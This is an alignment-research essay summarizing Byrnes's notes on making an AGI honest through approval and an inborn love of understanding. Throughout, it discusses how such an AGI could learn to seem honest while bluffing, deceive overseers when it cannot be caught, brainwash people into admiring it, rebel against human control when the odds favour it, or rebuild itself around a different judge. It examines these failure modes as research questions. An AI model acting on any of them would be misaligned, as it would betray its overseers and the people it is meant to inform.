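Honesty pleases Hugh 88 percent of the time and bluffing 80 percent, so the AGI has some reason to prefer honesty. But it could win his approval more often by predicting his reaction, being honest when he would welcome the truth and bluffing when the truth would annoy him and he was unlikely to notice the bluff. Byrnes points out that the AGI's successes all involve Hugh's approval but may not all involve honesty. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to *seem* honest, and to lie and cheat for approval when that works better.

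Byrnes doubts that the AGI would learn real honesty early enough for designers to stop adjusting its motives before it discovered bluffing. How the AGI comes across determines how Hugh reacts a moment later, and a system that learns by prediction will quickly learn the connection, but whether the AGI was really honest may make no visible difference for months.

He therefore leans toward the desire-first route. The designers would give the AGI an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. This alone would do little for safety, since anything that pursues goals will want to avoid confusion. But together with the social rewards, it might lead the AGI to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then to take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes believes this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty. He calls the resulting AGI a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd",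 which would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it.

This would also change who chooses the reference group. In the person-first route, the designers choose the judges, and the AGI takes its values from them. In the desire-first route, the designers choose a value, and the AGI uses it to find its own judges. Hartley found signs of the desire-first order in her new students. Researchers can mistake that order for the group's influence, but it could be an advantage for a designer, because the AGI's honesty would depend less on whom it happened to meet.

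Byrnes doesn't say whom such an AGI would admire. If it followed Bob's example, it might admire careful scientists, Byrnes himself, or another AGI that explained things better than any human could. An inborn love of understanding also doesn't guarantee honesty. Many people love a good explanation so much that they don't check whether it is true, and others are rigorous at work but lie to their spouses. Byrnes's main evidence is his own temperament and that of colleagues he considers similar. He admits that he probably likes the idea partly because it is familiar.

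Byrnes would still have the AGI want some approval from real people, because they are the ones it is supposed to inform. He thinks this desire encourages flattery but may also encourage respect for democratic fairness. He wants a balance between the motives but doesn't know what the right balance is.

### When nobody can catch it

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether approval could restrain something far more powerful than the people who give it. He sets out the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

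The pessimist thinks approval works among people of roughly equal power because they can catch and shame one another. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out. He imagines this only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible, and a superintelligence could make plans that carried no plausible risk of getting caught. If it wanted admiration above all, it could also brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human now can.

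The optimist replies that people also act from pride in front of judges they can't manipulate, such as cartoon characters. A living judge can work the same way. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes describes Alex, who reveres a man, also called Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and the real Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked. But Alex has to judge the plan before he carries it out, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. Imagining that reaction keeps Alex from tricking the real Hugh, unless he has a stronger motive to go ahead.

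The pessimist doubts that this kind of pride lasts without real people to sustain it. People lose their good sense in isolation, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, the optimist thinks, stayed "pretty sane and humble". His opponents might have disagreed, since his government held some of them for years without trial.

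The optimist's better argument draws on Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even though he knows it will annoy them. This suggests that what he fears is failing by his own standard. A commenter on the notes replied that someone who feels sure of being right may also expect others to agree eventually, in which case Byrnes is still counting on future approval.

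Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they developed in the right way, and he thinks the desire-first route is more promising. Studies of people give the pessimist somewhat more support. Norwegians looked up far fewer of their neighbors' incomes once the neighbors could find out, so pride had not been stopping them when they could search in secret. In the line-judging experiment by Abrams and colleagues, the participants' own group influenced them much less, but still somewhat, when they answered in private. None of these people could have made themselves permanently safe from discovery, as a superintelligence might.

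### Keeping an imagined judge accurate

An AGI that answered to an imagined Hugh would have other problems even if it never tried to deceive the real one. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out in 2018 that an imagined judge can be no wiser than the person it represents. If the AGI considers a new nanotechnology technique, the imagined Hugh wouldn't understand the words, let alone know whether he approves. One commenter proposed rewarding the AGI for explaining its plans until a simulated Hugh could follow them. This might help with honest plans, but an explanation that satisfies Hugh may still be wrong.

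Another commenter objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge who drifts away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for aligning an AGI. He was interested in people who act on principle even when those they care about most will despise them for it, because they show that a brain can work that way.

Byrnes's notes describe the underlying difficulty as a dilemma. If the designers keep updating the AGI's idea of Hugh from the real Hugh's reactions, it will eventually learn to produce those reactions in ways Hugh would hate if he understood them. If they stop updating it, the imagined Hugh gets out of date. His opinions may no longer mean what they once did, because he formed them about a world that the AGI now understands quite differently. Byrnes dislikes both options but mostly favors continued updating, since people already live that way. The AGI could also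 redesign itself or build a successor that admired someone else. Byrnes expects any version of his plan that works at all to be stable against this, but says he hasn't thought about it carefully.

Some researchers would avoid relying on one admired person to judge an AGI's actions. *Alignment is social*, a paper on lessons from human societies, criticizes current methods for treating alignment as a matter of learning individual preferences. It starts from the observation that human societies already face the problem of getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Having an AGI seek one person's approval is very different from this approach, and it would give whoever chose that person a great deal of power. A company could, for example, choose its own chief executive.

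*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI needs human-like drives, arguing that its principles need only produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations it actually meets. This is a lower standard than Byrnes's, and principles unrelated to pride or admiration could meet it. But the essay concedes that this argument doesn't settle every worry about an AI that also has long-term goals, because such an AI might find a plan its designers would hate that its principles technically allow.

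One reader of Byrnes's notes recommended a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to train AIs to avoid risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power, so it would cooperate without caring what anyone thought of it. Byrnes answered with an example in which a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. The AI could instead give honest advice about a dangerous rival AI, but the advice helps only if people take it. If the chance of that is under 50 percent, the AI does better to rebel. It might also take the payment and tell people what they want to hear. The reader suggested letting the AI carry out its plans without asking anyone. Byrnes objected that an AI with that much freedom would already be out of control.

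Byrnes next wants to study why people differ so much in personality. He suspects that much of the variation comes from inborn drives being stronger in some people than in others. If he could find out which strengths of these drives make a person care more about the truth than about pleasing the listener, AGI designers might be able to copy them. One commenter who had looked into the research warned him that little of it links personality to genes or the brain, and that he might not find anything.
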